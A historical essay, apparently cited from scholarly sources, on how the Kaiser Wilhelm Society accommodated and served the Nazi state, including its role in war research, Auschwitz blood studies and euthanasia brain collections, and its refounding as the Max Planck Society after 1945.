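The last part of the plan worked better. No commissioner took over the Society, and it kept its name and its own administration. Hachtmann finds only three appointments of directors between 1933 and 1945 in which politics mattered more than science. Two were at Haber's institute, and the third was that of Werner Hoppenstedt, an early party member who ran an institute for cultural studies in Rome. A defender of self-coordination could reasonably say that a commissioner would have dismissed the same people and then replaced many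 more directors.

But it's hard to know how much of this the Society owed to its policy, because its leaders already agreed with the government about a good deal, which gave the government less reason to impose directors on them. Planck told the Society's general meeting on 23 May 1933 that nobody who could work was now allowed to stand idly by, and he cited Hitler's call for all Germans to help rebuild the country (Hachtmann 2004, *Eine Erfolgsgeschichte?*).

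Compliance didn't immediately win the ministry's trust. In December 1933 Theodor Vahlen, a senior ministry official, accused the Society of abandoning its military duties under pacifist influence. Planck rejected the charge "most emphatically" and replied that the Society had quietly stayed in touch with the Defence Ministry throughout the Versailles restrictions. Nobody in Vahlen's ministry repeated the accusation. Hachtmann thinks Vahlen and Rust were new to their jobs and badly informed.

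Planck compared the policy to a tree in the wind, which bends when it must and straightens when the pressure drops. Historians have disagreed about whether the Society ever reasserted itself. Kristie Macrakis, whose 1993 book Heim and colleagues discuss, saw "accommodation and passive opposition". Researchers in the later programme that Heim and colleagues describe rejected this reading. They argued that any institution would have defended its autonomy and that doing so was not opposition. Their view fits the dismissals better, since the Society enforced the law and objected mainly when it was about to lose a famous scientist.

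The Society then made smaller concessions. Glum recalled in his memoirs that it replaced its green and yellow flag with the swastika, and that he and the president gave the Hitler salute on official occasions (cited in Przyrembel 2004, *Friedrich Glum und Ernst Telschow*).

### How the ministry took over Haber's institute

Haber spent his last months in office trying to arrange his succession. As late as April he hoped to hand the institute to James Franck, his former colleague from the gas unit, but this was no longer realistic because Franck was of Jewish descent. Another plan, to merge the institute with the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics under Max von Laue and Karl Friedrich Bonhoeffer, also failed.

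In mid-July Planck and the General Administration chose Otto Hahn, the director of the chemistry institute next door, as acting director, which was a sensible choice by the Society's usual standards. On 4 August the Prussian Ministry of Culture overruled them. It informed the Society that Jander was acting director with immediate effect and would visit the institute the next day.

Hahn carried on until mid-October while the Society tried to reverse the decision, but it had no chance once the Defence Ministry also backed Jander. Planck made clear in a letter to the education minister on 4 October that the choice rested entirely on the Defence Ministry's special requirements. Jander was a recognised expert in his field, but he had produced no fundamentally new results and would not normally have been a candidate to succeed Haber.

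One of Jander's first acts was to dismiss all the scientists who had survived the first purge, including those on temporary projects with outside funding. He kept most of the technicians, whose skills would have been hard to replace. Friedrich Epstein, a chemist who had been at the institute since 1912, left in early November, bitter about the General Administration's half-hearted support, and emigrated to France. After occupying France, the Germans deported him to Auschwitz, where he was killed in 1943.

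The second purge followed from the director's sole power over scientific appointments, not from the Civil Service Law. That power had protected the institute from interference for two decades, but now it let the ministry control the entire scientific staff by appointing the director. Jander looked for men with "discretion, tenacity, discipline, dutifulness in the old Prussian sense and manliness". He brought in two former Göttingen colleagues, Peter Adolf Thiessen and Rudolf Mentzel, as department heads, and a third man from Hamburg. By the spring of 1934 the institute was ready for military work.

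The Society resisted, mainly by arguing about building plans and money. It wanted to choose the director itself, and it wanted a more distinguished one. It also feared that it would gradually lose control of the institute, as it had in the First World War. James and colleagues conclude that the new military purpose was not the real issue, since Planck was happy to support it in the "interests of the Fatherland".

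Jander lasted only until the spring of 1935, when the new national Ministry of Education moved him to a professorship in Greifswald. Mentzel, his subordinate at the institute, was also a senior official in the ministry, which had taken over responsibility for the Society in the summer of 1934, so Jander was in effect giving orders to his own superior. Jander also sympathised with the wing of the party around Gregor Strasser, which lost its influence after Strasser's murder that summer.

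The Society had a second chance to choose its own director, and Planck proposed the Nobel laureate Hans Fischer, Bonhoeffer and the physical chemist Arnold Eucken. The ministry rejected Fischer because he was an organic chemist, and also rejected the other two. Thiessen, who had joined the party in 1922, became acting director on 1 April. About a week later, Mentzel told the Society's administrative board that Thiessen was also the ministry's candidate for the permanent post and that the Defence Ministry had already approved him.

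Planck asked for a compromise between the army's needs and scientific rank. The ministry refused and appointed Thiessen on 20 May. At a meeting a month later, Planck recorded that the appointment had come about in an "unusual manner" and said he looked forward to working with the new director. Hachtmann notes that Jander and Thiessen both had real scientific merits, so their appointments were not simply rewards for party service. But the Society had lost control of the same appointment twice in two years, and the second time it knew in advance what the ministry wanted.

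### The Haber memorial

Haber died in Basel on 29 January 1934. Planck decided that the Society should hold a memorial with the German physical and chemical societies on the first anniversary of his death. The Ministry of Education regarded the memorial as an insult to the government and banned all its employees from attending, including every university professor in the country.

Planck went ahead with the event. He had support in industry, the army and the Defence Ministry, where people remembered Haber's work in the First World War. The Ministry of Education kept its ban but allowed the Society to hold the event as a "purely internal and private celebration". Professors could apply for an exemption, but few did, and many sent their wives instead. Even Laue, who had openly defied the National Socialists before, stayed away.

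Only Planck and Hahn spoke at the ceremony. Bonhoeffer had written a lecture, but as a university teacher he was not allowed to attend, so Hahn read it for him. Planck was a retired professor and Hahn's institute got most of its money from industry, so the ministry had less control over them than over their colleagues at the universities. The Society's private status also let the ministry tolerate the event without approving it.

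*The German Physical Society under National Socialism*, published in Physics Today, describes the Haber memorial as the last act of public dissent by that society's leaders. James and colleagues call it a high point of dissent among the academic elite but doubt that it was real resistance, because the speakers avoided politics and most of those involved showed no exceptional courage. It was also an unusually easy case for the Kaiser Wilhelm Society to win, because Haber was dead, so the ministry did not have to give anyone a job, and the army was on his side.

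### How long could industrial money protect someone?

The case of Lise Meitner, a physicist who headed a department at Hahn's institute, is a better test of whether such an institute could keep a living employee whom the government wanted to remove. She came from a Jewish family in Vienna and was an Austrian citizen. In 1933 she lost her right to teach at Berlin University, a state institution, but kept her post at the chemistry institute. She was still working there in March 1938, when Germany annexed Austria and she lost the protection of her foreign citizenship. That July she fled to the Netherlands and then went on to Sweden.

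Meitner therefore kept her position for about five years after the institute next door had lost its Jewish scientists. Industrial funding was important because it kept the chemistry institute outside the 50 percent rule. Her Austrian citizenship also protected her, and we cannot tell from her case how much each contributed, but industrial funding was not enough once she lost that citizenship. She was also famous and had a director who valued her, so most people in her position probably could not have expected to last as long.

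Companies also sometimes helped by hiring people the state had driven out. Hartmut Kallmann, Haber's closest assistant, lost his post in 1933 and failed to emigrate. He found work at the chemical company IG Farben and the electrical company AEG, and survived in Germany because his marriage to a non-Jewish woman gave him some legal protection. This hiring kept individual scientists employed, but it did not help the institutes they had left stay independent.

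### From Planck to Vögler

The Society's presidents served without pay, so the General Administration handled its daily business with a staff of about 20 in 1933 and nearly 30 by 1942. The head of this office had a great deal of influence. In 1937, the Society got both a new president and a new head of the General Administration.

Before 1933 the Society protected itself by inviting ministers, senior officials and industrialists to join its senate or become supporting members. When it asked the state for money, the official it dealt with was therefore usually one of its own senators or members. Hachtmann (2010), in *Im Spannungsfeld zwischen Staat und Wissenschaft*, describes this as the Society negotiating with itself.

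The arrangement worked well as long as those officials put the Society's interests first. After 1933 the Society reorganised its senate as part of self-coordination, and the government could use the same seats to gain influence over it. The clearest example is Mentzel, the official who had announced Thiessen's appointment to the board. He became a senator and a member of the president's advisory board in 1937, the year the senate accepted the ministry's new statutes. In 1941 he became the Society's second vice-president.

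Glum had been very good at networking in the conservative clubs where politicians and industrialists met, but these clubs lost most of their importance in 1933. He admired Mussolini and welcomed Hitler's government, though he never joined the National Socialist party. He also kept giving the party advice in public. In October 1933, for example, he wrote in a Berlin newspaper that many members of its organisations had joined out of envy and resentment. Hachtmann argues that the party wanted experts who would work for it, not intellectuals who commented on its performance. Glum lost his post in 1937, when Planck's presidency also ended.

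Glum's successor, Ernst Telschow, had joined the office as an administrative assistant in 1931 and quietly became a party member in May 1933. He rarely spoke about politics in public. In July 1936, at the request of IG Farben, he became research coordinator in the government's office for raw materials and foreign exchange. This gave him a central position in national science policy a year before he took over from Glum. He was on first-name terms with Mentzel and built connections with many leading figures in the regime.

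The Society's income rose from 5.7 million marks in 1936 to 9.6 million in 1938. Hachtmann gives Telschow much of the credit, perhaps a little too much, since rearmament sped up in the autumn of 1936 and the government would have wanted more from the Society's laboratories whoever was in charge. But Telschow was clearly better than Glum at turning that interest into budgets. Hachtmann calculates that the state provided 88 percent of the Society's income in 1937, though he regards his figures for these years as only a rough guide.

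The two presidents who followed Planck came from industry. Carl Bosch, a chemist and the leading figure at IG Farben, took office in the middle of 1937 and died in April 1940. Telschow then ran the Society without a president for more than a year, until the steel industrialist Albert Vögler took office in July 1941. Vögler had been close to the regime's leaders from the start, and Hachtmann considers him more influential in the Society than Planck even in 1933. He also had close ties to Albert Speer, armaments minister from 1942, from whom he could get almost anything he wanted. Vögler killed himself on 14 April 1945.

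Macrakis suggests that the Society chose presidents from industry for practical reasons, such as the hope that they might protect science from the state. That would have reversed Harnack's original scheme. But by 1937 large companies were profiting heavily from rearmament, and Vögler had been pressing since 1933 for science to serve it. He had little reason to shield the institutes from a government whose aims he shared.

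Telschow's correspondence illustrates what self-coordination had become by then. At the end of 1937 Ludwig Prandtl, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Fluid Dynamics, asked the General Administration to help Otto Flachsbart, a former department head at the institute. Flachsbart had become a professor in Hannover, and the state had forced him into early retirement because his wife was Jewish. Prandtl wanted the Society to speak to the education minister. Telschow replied in June 1938 that, given the "state of affairs", an appeal was completely hopeless and could harm the Society as a whole.

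Telschow may well have been right that an appeal would fail. But Planck had at least gone to Hitler in 1933 and held the memorial in 1935 against the ministry's wishes. Telschow wasn't willing to make an appeal, even though the Society was richer and better connected than it had been under Planck.

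## Were the institutes forced to serve the National Socialist state?

The state purged the Society's staff by law and twice imposed a director on Haber's old institute. It could have dictated research in the same way, but it mostly did not have to. According to the Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism*, researchers often cooperated "willingly and without compulsion", because they could pursue their own scientific interests while serving the regime's goals. Historians call this self-mobilisation, meaning that scientists offered their work to the state without waiting for an order. The term fits some institutes better than others. The army took over the physics institute, but nobody seems to have pushed the anthropologists or the brain researchers into the worst things they did.

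### Chemical weapons

The ministry had chosen Jander and then Thiessen because the armed forces wanted gas research in Dahlem. If the state forced a line of research on any institute, it was probably this one.

But the army now had its own laboratories, so Dahlem did not become the centre of German gas research again. Schmaltz (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*, describes a testing ground at Raubkammer in northern Germany with an average of 500 employees, and up to 800 in 1944. Another 450 people worked at a laboratory in the old citadel at Spandau, Berlin. The army also set up outposts at universities, and several Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes joined this network after 1933. By the Second World War the army mainly needed the Society's chemists for their expertise.

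The best-known result was the nerve agent soman, which Richard Kuhn's group discovered in 1944 while working for the army, though Germany never used it in battle. The army had not imposed Kuhn, a Nobel laureate, on the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg, where he had worked since before 1933.

Responsibility for the gas experiments on concentration camp prisoners lies mainly outside the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes. SS doctors and university scientists ran most of the experiments that Schmaltz describes, at Sachsenhausen in 1939, at Natzweiler from 1942 to 1944 and at Neuengamme from December 1944. Army experts knew about some of them. Wolfgang Wirth of the Military Medical Academy denied this in 1947, but admitted in 1951 that he had visited Sachsenhausen and seen the victims. From autumn 1944 the military and the companies involved destroyed their records and gave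 orders only by word of mouth, so the full extent of anyone's involvement is hard to establish.

### The physics institute and Peter Debye

The Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics is the best example of an institute that lost its independence by force, but even here scientists approached the military first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission at the chemistry institute in December 1938. The following April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote unprompted to the military authorities that fission might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any existing one.

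When war broke out in September 1939, the Army Ordnance Office started a uranium project and wanted the physics institute as its centre. The institute was new and very well equipped, and the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for its building. Its director, Peter Debye, was Dutch, and the authorities would not let a foreigner run secret military research. That September Telschow told him he would have to become a German citizen or step down as director.

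Debye refused to change his citizenship. He negotiated a leave of absence and left in January 1940 for the United States, where Cornell University had invited him to lecture. He never returned to the institute, though he remained its director on paper. The army put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge.

Debye lost his institute by refusing, but he soon became head of Cornell's chemistry department. Few of his staff could have expected a similar offer. His refusal is weak evidence of opposition to the regime. He had helped Lise Meitner escape in July 1938, but that December, as chairman of the German Physical Society, he signed a letter asking its remaining Jewish members to resign.

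The army now decided who ran the institute, what its main project was and who could read the results. Several of the institute's physicists, including Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Karl Wirtz, worked willingly on the uranium project, and Werner Heisenberg came from Leipzig to advise them. Max von Laue, the deputy director, took no part in the project and kept his position.

By early 1942 the army had concluded that uranium would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. It returned the institute to the Society that year, and the Reich Research Council, a government funding body, took over the project. Diebner had to leave, and the Society gave Heisenberg the title "director at the institute" rather than "director of the institute" because Debye was still officially the director.

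So the Society got its institute back because the army no longer needed it. The Society could again choose the director and the research programme, and it chose to continue the project the army had started, with little change. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues presented their work to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who recalled in his memoirs that he had offered them more money than they knew how to use.

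### Plant breeding for self-sufficiency and conquest

The plant breeders at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Breeding Research, east of Berlin, had to change little about their work. Emil Fischer had wanted the Society to find domestic substitutes for imports, and the breeders were already doing this before Hitler came to power. In the late 1920s Reinhold von Sengbusch bred a lupin without the usual bitter poisons, so German farmers could grow more of their own protein feed. The National Socialists wanted autarky, or national self-sufficiency, so that a blockade could not starve Germany as it had in the First World War. The breeders therefore received more support for work they already believed in.

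The Society also had close ties to the officials responsible for food. Herbert Backe, the leading official in the Ministry of Food and Agriculture, became a vice-president of the Society in 1941. That year he also helped plan the starvation of millions of people in the occupied Soviet Union.

According to the Max Planck Society, after the conquest of eastern Europe the institute's breeders supported the plan to settle Germans there by developing crop varieties suited to the harsh climate of parts of the occupied territories.

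Rubber was also scarce, so the breeders worked on kok-saghyz, a Central Asian dandelion whose roots contain it. In 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, took charge of the national programme for rubber plants. From 1944 the institute ran a breeding station for them at Auschwitz, where women prisoners from the camp did forced labour. The scientific work was ordinary plant breeding, and probably no one would have objected to it in peacetime. The use of prisoners made it criminal, as did, more broadly, the plan for the conquered land.

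### The anthropology institute and Auschwitz

Eugen Fischer opened the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics in Dahlem in 1927. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund it. Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, had supporters in many countries. In July 1933 the new German government passed a law that let special courts order the sterilisation of people with supposedly hereditary conditions. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under this law.

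Fischer's institute supported this policy from the start. The Max Planck Society finds that its scientists helped to draft racial legislation and promoted the regime's racial ideas among lawyers, doctors and nurses. According to a memorial plaque quoted by Heim and colleagues, they also trained SS doctors and judges for the sterilisation courts, and wrote reports on people's ancestry and on candidates for sterilisation. In 1937 Fischer and his colleagues examined children in the Rhineland whose fathers had been French colonial soldiers. The authorities then sterilised these children in secret, which was illegal even under the 1933 law.

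The regime did put some pressure on the institute at first. In 1933 Hermann Muckermann, a Catholic who headed the eugenics department, lost his post, and the racial hygienist Fritz Lenz replaced him. But Fischer seems to have needed little persuading. He did all this work for the regime's racial policy before he joined the party in 1940.

Otmar von Verschuer succeeded Fischer in 1942 and began a project on "specific proteins" in human blood the following year. *Zweihundert Blutproben aus Auschwitz* (Trunk, 2003) reconstructs the project from Verschuer's short progress reports and letters. The German Research Foundation, successor to the Emergency Association that Haber helped to found, paid for it. Laboratory supplies were easier to get because the armed forces classed the project as important to the war, though at the lowest level of urgency.

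Trunk thinks Verschuer was looking for a blood test for race. Anthropologists had wanted one for years, because measurements of skulls and eye colour did not clearly separate their supposed races. Blood groups had not helped either. One "biochemical race index" compared how common types A and B were in each country, and gave almost the same figure for Poland as for China.

Verschuer's new method relied on the physiologist Emil Abderhalden's theory that an animal makes special enzymes to break down each foreign protein that enters its body. If different races had different blood proteins, rabbits injected with those proteins should produce different enzymes. Later research discredited the theory, so the project could not have worked whatever blood Verschuer used.

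For this he needed blood from people of many origins. By 1943 German hospitals had few such patients, but the concentration camps held large numbers of them. Verschuer also had a contact at Auschwitz, his former student Josef Mengele. Mengele had written his medical dissertation under him in Frankfurt and joined the SS in 1938. He returned from the Eastern Front in January 1943 and began to work at Verschuer's institute as a guest. On 30 May he became a camp doctor at Auschwitz, where he helped to decide which new arrivals the SS would kill at once. (The Max Planck Society dates Verschuer's contact with Mengele as camp doctor from 1942, which is a year too early.)

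In March 1944 Verschuer reported to the German Research Foundation that Mengele had joined the project. He named Mengele's post at Auschwitz and said Himmler had approved collecting blood there from "the most varied racial groups". By October Verschuer's laboratory had processed samples from more than 200 people. Günther Hillmann, a protein specialist at Adolf Butenandt's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biochemistry, helped with the method.

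We can't be sure how much of this Verschuer planned. Some historians suspect that he got Mengele sent to Auschwitz, but Trunk finds no evidence that he had such influence over the SS. Mengele's predecessor had fallen ill, and Mengele was available. We also don't know how much Verschuer knew about the killing. His son remembered Mengele telling the family over dinner that the work was horrible and that he could not talk about it. Verschuer claimed after the war that he had asked Mengele about the rumours and that Mengele had denied them.

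The geneticist Benno Müller-Hill, who first drew attention to the project in 1984, came to believe that Mengele deliberately infected prisoners with tuberculosis to compare their resistance. Trunk argues that this contradicts some of the sources and that lethal experiments are not plausible for this project. The disagreement matters a good deal for judging Butenandt, whose institute helped, but less for the question of compulsion. On either account, Verschuer proposed the research, sought a grant for it and took blood from prisoners who could not refuse.

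The institute also received body parts of murdered prisoners from Mengele. They included eyes for Karin Magnussen, a biologist there who studied eye colour.

### Brain research and the "euthanasia" killings

In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised the killing of psychiatric patients, which officials called "euthanasia". In the centrally organised part of the programme, known as Aktion T4, staff at killing centres murdered about 70,000 people with carbon monoxide. Hitler halted T4 in August 1941, but hospital staff continued to kill patients by starvation and overdoses. A separate programme killed disabled children.

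Many of the victims' brains went to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Brain Research at Berlin-Buch. In *Hirnforschung und Krankenmord*, Schmuhl (2002) counts some 700 that the institute's scientists examined between 1940 and 1945. He traces the institute's close ties to the killing programme back to a change of leadership in 1937. The regime had forced out the founding director, Oskar Vogt, and Hugo Spatz replaced him. Julius Hallervorden became head of the department that studied diseased brain tissue.

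Hallervorden remained responsible for post-mortem examinations at all the asylums in the province of Brandenburg. In 1936 and 1937 he had worked at an asylum in Potsdam, where he met Hans Heinze, later one of the main perpetrators in the killing of children. When the murders began, the institute therefore already had a regular supply of brains from the asylums where many of the victims lived.

Hallervorden took an active part in obtaining victims' brains. On 28 October 1940 the T4 staff at Brandenburg gassed a group of children, 33 of whom the political scientist Götz Aly later identified. Weindling, Hohendorf and colleagues (2021) write in *The problematic legacy of victim specimens from the Nazi era* that Hallervorden was personally involved in removing the brains. In 1945 he told Leo Alexander, an American war crimes investigator, that he had asked the organisers to save the brains for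 him if they were going to kill all these people. This is Alexander's account, but it fits Hallervorden's known behaviour.

It's less certain whether Hallervorden's research interests influenced who died. Peiffer (2005), in *Wissenschaftliches Erkenntnisstreben als Tötungsmotiv?*, found that the victims' diagnoses matched the interests of Hallervorden and Heinze, and considers their influence highly probable. But the diagnoses could also match if the two men only chose which of the dead to examine. Weindling and colleagues leave open whether Hallervorden helped to select the children. The institute's successor, the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, goes further, stating in *Full transparency about institute's history* that Spatz and Hallervorden "supported and allowed" the killings.

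The army gave the institute another source of brains and a practical reason to cooperate. In 1939 Hallervorden set up a research group with military pathologists to study nervous system injuries, which kept the institute's staff away from the front. In 1940 the group was short of brains. German authorities in occupied Warsaw required post-mortems on people who had died of typhus, and military pathologists sent the brains to Berlin. Weindling and colleagues have identified 149 of these typhus victims by name, 129 of them Jews. Some had caught the disease in overcrowded shelters after the Germans drove them from their homes. In 1943 Hallervorden published an article on typhus in a military medical journal, with pictures of tissue from at least two Polish victims.

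The Society's psychiatric institute in Munich also collected brains, receiving them from 1,689 people between 1939 and 1945. No evidence has emerged that these included T4 victims, but some were children whom hospital staff had murdered at Eglfing-Haar and other Bavarian asylums. The institute had employed pathologists at Eglfing-Haar since 1926, with money from the Bavarian state and its districts. It could therefore keep receiving brains through the same channels without anyone there having to make a new decision to take part.

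Historians have argued about how far Ernst Rüdin, who headed genetic research at the Munich institute, was responsible for crimes elsewhere. The medical historian Volker Roelcke linked him, partly through his assistant Julius Deussen, to research at Heidelberg on disabled children whom the programme killed. Roelcke had traced Deussen's link to Munich up to 1945, but Weber, the archivist of the institute's successor, treated the link after 1940 as disputed in *Geschichte der Kaiser-Wilhelm-Gesellschaft im Nationalsozialismus* (2002). Weber also thought it was too early for a final judgement on the Society's brain research and psychiatry.

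Later work has tended to make the record look worse. The Max Planck Society's *Victims database goes online* reports that researchers misused the brains of significantly more people than historians had assumed, and that about half of these "euthanasia" victims were children under ten.

### What did it cost to refuse?

It is hard to say what would have happened to scientists who openly refused, because so few people at the Society tried it. Haber resigned over the dismissals and Debye over his citizenship, but neither was refusing to do a particular piece of research, and both were famous enough to find places abroad. Scientists who only wanted to stay out of the way seem to have faced fairly mild consequences. Laue, Hahn and Planck were sceptical of the regime, and the Max Planck Society finds that they stopped appearing in public and avoided conflict with the regime. Avoiding politics did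 not always keep scientists out of war work, though, since Hahn's institute contributed to the uranium project.

Junior scientists had less choice. They depended on a director who controlled their jobs and projects, and a young man without a place in war research could be sent to the front. An institute that did nothing for the war would also have struggled to get supplies. These pressures help to explain why so many institutes looked for military contracts, but they explain the crimes much less convincingly. Institutes could have supported the war effort in many ways without requesting blood from Auschwitz, and a brain researcher could have studied wounded soldiers instead of collecting the brains of murdered children.

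Heim and colleagues conclude that the regime did not force scientists to do criminal research. Missing records make it difficult to rule out every exception, but after 1945 the scientists had a strong motive to produce any evidence of coercion. Verschuer claimed that the SS had sent Mengele to Auschwitz against Mengele's will, but that would not explain why Verschuer himself used the samples.

### Survival or success?

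In her 1993 book, Kristie Macrakis based her case for "passive opposition" on a comparison with the universities. She argued that the Society came through the period "more intact", that basic biological research survived there, and that it took in scientists whom the universities had barred. Elisabeth Schiemann, for example, a botanist who opposed the regime's racial policy, lost her right to teach at Berlin University in 1940 and found a post at a new Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in 1943. Macrakis accepted that there was "some complicity" during the war, as the Society gradually became more integrated with the state.

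The historians in the research programme that the Max Planck Society commissioned in the late 1990s rejected most of this. Heim and colleagues summarise their conclusions, which were that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society prospered under Hitler, pursued its own goals with great success and belonged to a system of domination that ended in genocide. Hachtmann likewise describes these years as more a success story than a struggle for survival, and gives much of the credit to the Society's General Administration.

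Reinhard Rürup, one of the two historians who led the programme, argued that quite a few researchers had tried "to instrumentalize the political system for their own goals". He was responding to scientists who often said after 1945 that the regime had used them, when in his view it was often the other way round. The idea draws on the work of the historian Mitchell Ash, who sees science and politics as resources for each other. Politicians get expertise and prestige, and scientists get money, influence and access they could not otherwise have. On this view, a scientist could take part without being a fanatical National Socialist, simply out of ambition and because the regime seemed to offer a way to solve a research problem.

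Verschuer's case is probably the best evidence for Rürup's view. His scientific question predated the war, and the camp could supply blood that he could no longer easily get from hospitals. Hallervorden's interest in brain disease also predated the killings.

The programme's other main finding, according to Heim and colleagues, is that the regime differed from democratic states in the freedom it gave scientists. It loosened or removed ethical controls on research on whole groups of people and let researchers take advantage. Germany had been ahead of most countries in regulating such research. In 1931 the Interior Ministry issued guidelines that prohibited experiments on people without their consent. According to Schmaltz, military researchers either ignored these guidelines or did not know about them. Yet the regime was evidently able to regulate research when it wanted to, since it passed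 an animal protection law in 1933, and in 1939 the army's medical service restricted animal experiments to scientific laboratories.

There are good reasons to doubt that Rürup's claim describes the whole Society. He was speaking at a conference on biomedical research and human experiments, subjects on which the evidence that scientists took the initiative is unusually strong. The ministry imposed Thiessen for military reasons, and the army occupied the physics institute. Rürup himself said "not a few" researchers, so most could have done nothing of the kind. Renn, Kant and Kolboske warn in *Stationen der KWG/MPG* that the programme itself showed how risky sweeping generalisations about the Society are.

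Heim and colleagues also go too far when they say that Germany could fight for six years only because its leading scientists were mobilised or mobilised themselves. Scientists clearly helped, but so did forced labour and the food and raw materials that Germany took from occupied Europe. These effects would be very difficult to separate.

The later historians explain the Society's behaviour better than Macrakis does. Macrakis was right that the Society protected some people and some basic research. But to count as even passive opposition, its behaviour had to deny the regime something it wanted, and there is little sign of this after the Haber memorial in 1935. Basic biology did little to hinder a government that was also getting weapons research, crops and racial expertise from the same organisation.

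But they may understate the role of force at the beginning. By 1939 the state had driven out Jewish scientists and several critics, replaced directors at some important institutes and shown everyone else what happened to people who objected. Nobody ordered the scientists who then volunteered to do so, but the state had already removed many of the colleagues most likely to refuse.

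## How did the Society regain independence after 1945?

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Society had no president, and the four occupying powers could decide whether it would continue. Its own preparations had slightly improved its chances of surviving. From 1943 it had moved institutes out of Berlin to escape the bombing, mostly to the rural south and south-west, and about three-quarters of their scientific staff had left the city by the end of the war. In February 1945 Telschow moved the General Administration to Göttingen without the German authorities noticing. He also put a large donation from industry into a bank account there. Göttingen soon became part of the British zone, which was very lucky for the Society.

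Planck, who was 87, became acting president in July and offered the permanent post to Otto Hahn. Hahn was then at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British were holding ten German scientists and secretly recording their conversations.

The Society also had a rival leader in Berlin, where the Soviet-backed city administration had appointed Robert Havemann, a communist chemist whom the National Socialists had imprisoned. He revoked Telschow's powers and tried to take over the Society's bank accounts. Telschow kept the accounts with British help. According to Balcar (2024), in *Die MPG in ihrer Zeit*, this money held the scattered institutes together when many of them had lost their other income.

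### Dissolve it or rebuild it?

The Americans wanted to dissolve the Society as an "institution of the Third Reich". *Die Ursprünge der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (Balcar, 2019) summarises their two reasons: the state had paid for a growing share of the Society's work under Hitler, and the Society had done war research on a large scale. Both were true, but the Americans left out the Society's part in the regime's crimes, which would have been a better reason than either.

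In May 1945 a committee of British experts took a different view of the danger from science, reporting that bans on research didn't work and that the Allies should control its results instead. *The British Roots of the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (Oexle, 1995) traces this idea into government policy. The physicist Patrick Blackett, an adviser to the new Labour government, took the idea to Farm Hall in September. On 2 October he and other leading British scientists met Hahn, Heisenberg and Laue in London to discuss how to rebuild German science. In November a cabinet committee approved a directive that left basic research free and restricted applied research in fields with military uses.

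Historians disagree about why the British were so helpful. Balcar points out that the British hoped to share in the results, and that their zone contained 17 Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes while the American zone had eight. Oexle finds such explanations unsatisfactory and stresses the trust between physicists who had known each other before the war, many through Ernest Rutherford's laboratory. Trust probably explains why the British chose Hahn, but they also had to run a ruined part of Germany, and working institutes were useful to them.

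Bertie Blount, the British military government's officer for science, did more for the Society than any other official. He was a chemist with a doctorate from Frankfurt, and his office was on the same site in Göttingen as the General Administration. He became close to Telschow and passed on confidential news.

By August 1946, the Allied Control Council, through which the four powers jointly governed Germany, had taken up an American proposal to dissolve the Society. Balcar writes that the Council formally decided on dissolution on 2 August. Kolboske, Renn and colleagues (2018) write in *The beginnings of a research giant* that the Council discussed the matter, and that the Soviet and French delegates approved a draft law but the British did not. The Council probably agreed in principle and then never passed the law. The scientists in Göttingen knew little about these discussions and thought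 they had to act quickly.

### Two foundings

Blount suggested re-founding the Society under a different name. The British objected to "Kaiser Wilhelm", which Henry Dale, president of the Royal Society, reportedly associated with rattling sabres. Dale proposed Max Planck's name instead, and Hahn reluctantly agreed. On 11 September 1946 the scientists founded the Max Planck Society in the British zone, at a theological college in Bad Driburg. It had 13 institutes, with Hahn as president and Telschow as chief administrator.

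The Americans still refused to allow the Society in their zone. In March 1947 the American official Carl Nordstrom urged Hahn to tell the institutes there that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society no longer existed, but Hahn refused. The Bavarian government also opposed him, arguing that men such as Backe and Vögler had held high positions in the old Society. Balcar can't tell whether this was Bavaria's real reason or whether it simply wanted to keep control of its institutes.

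Hahn met the American military governor, Lucius Clay, on 4 August. Clay told him that the Control Council had dissolved the Society. Hahn asked for this in writing, and Clay promised to reconsider. Five weeks later an American official came to Göttingen to congratulate Hahn and told him that his meeting with Clay had changed American policy. Hahn was clearly persuasive, though the historian Mark Walker, cited by Balcar, finds that the Americans received a distorted account of what the Society's members had done under Hitler. The timing also helped. The British and Americans had merged the economies of their zones that January, and Kocka (2023) argues that the Americans accepted the British position only when they began to want West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union.

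Clay required the new organisation to be independent of both the state and industry, and open to further institutes. The members dissolved the first Max Planck Society on 24 February 1948 and two days later founded a second one for both zones. Its statutes described it as an association of free research institutes that belonged "neither to the state nor to industry".

The institutes in the French zone were in less of a hurry to join. Their French supervisor in Tübingen, André Lwoff, was a respected biologist, the local state government paid them well, and several directors disliked Telschow. This arrangement ended with the currency reform of June 1948. By March 1949 the state could pay only 70 percent of the scientists' salaries, and France dropped its opposition to avoid losing them. All three Western powers recognised the Max Planck Society on 8 July 1949, and the French-zone institutes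 joined that autumn. Haber's old institute and others in West Berlin followed in 1953. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society existed on paper until its members dissolved it in 1960.

### Who would pay?

The clause about the state and industry covered ownership of the institutes but left their funding unsettled. Industry was in crisis after the war, and the currency reform wiped out the Society's remaining reserves. Balcar and Renn note in *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG* that the Max Planck Society depended largely on public money from the start.

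There was no West German government yet, so the states had to fund the institutes. At first each zone had its own system, and institutes in the American and French zones had to negotiate with their local finance ministries every year. No single state could afford a large national institute for long. In March 1947 Friedrich Glum, who had headed the General Administration and now worked for the Bavarian government, proposed that the states pay for such institutes together. Three states in the American zone agreed that June, with Bavaria paying half and Hesse and Württemberg-Baden a quarter each.

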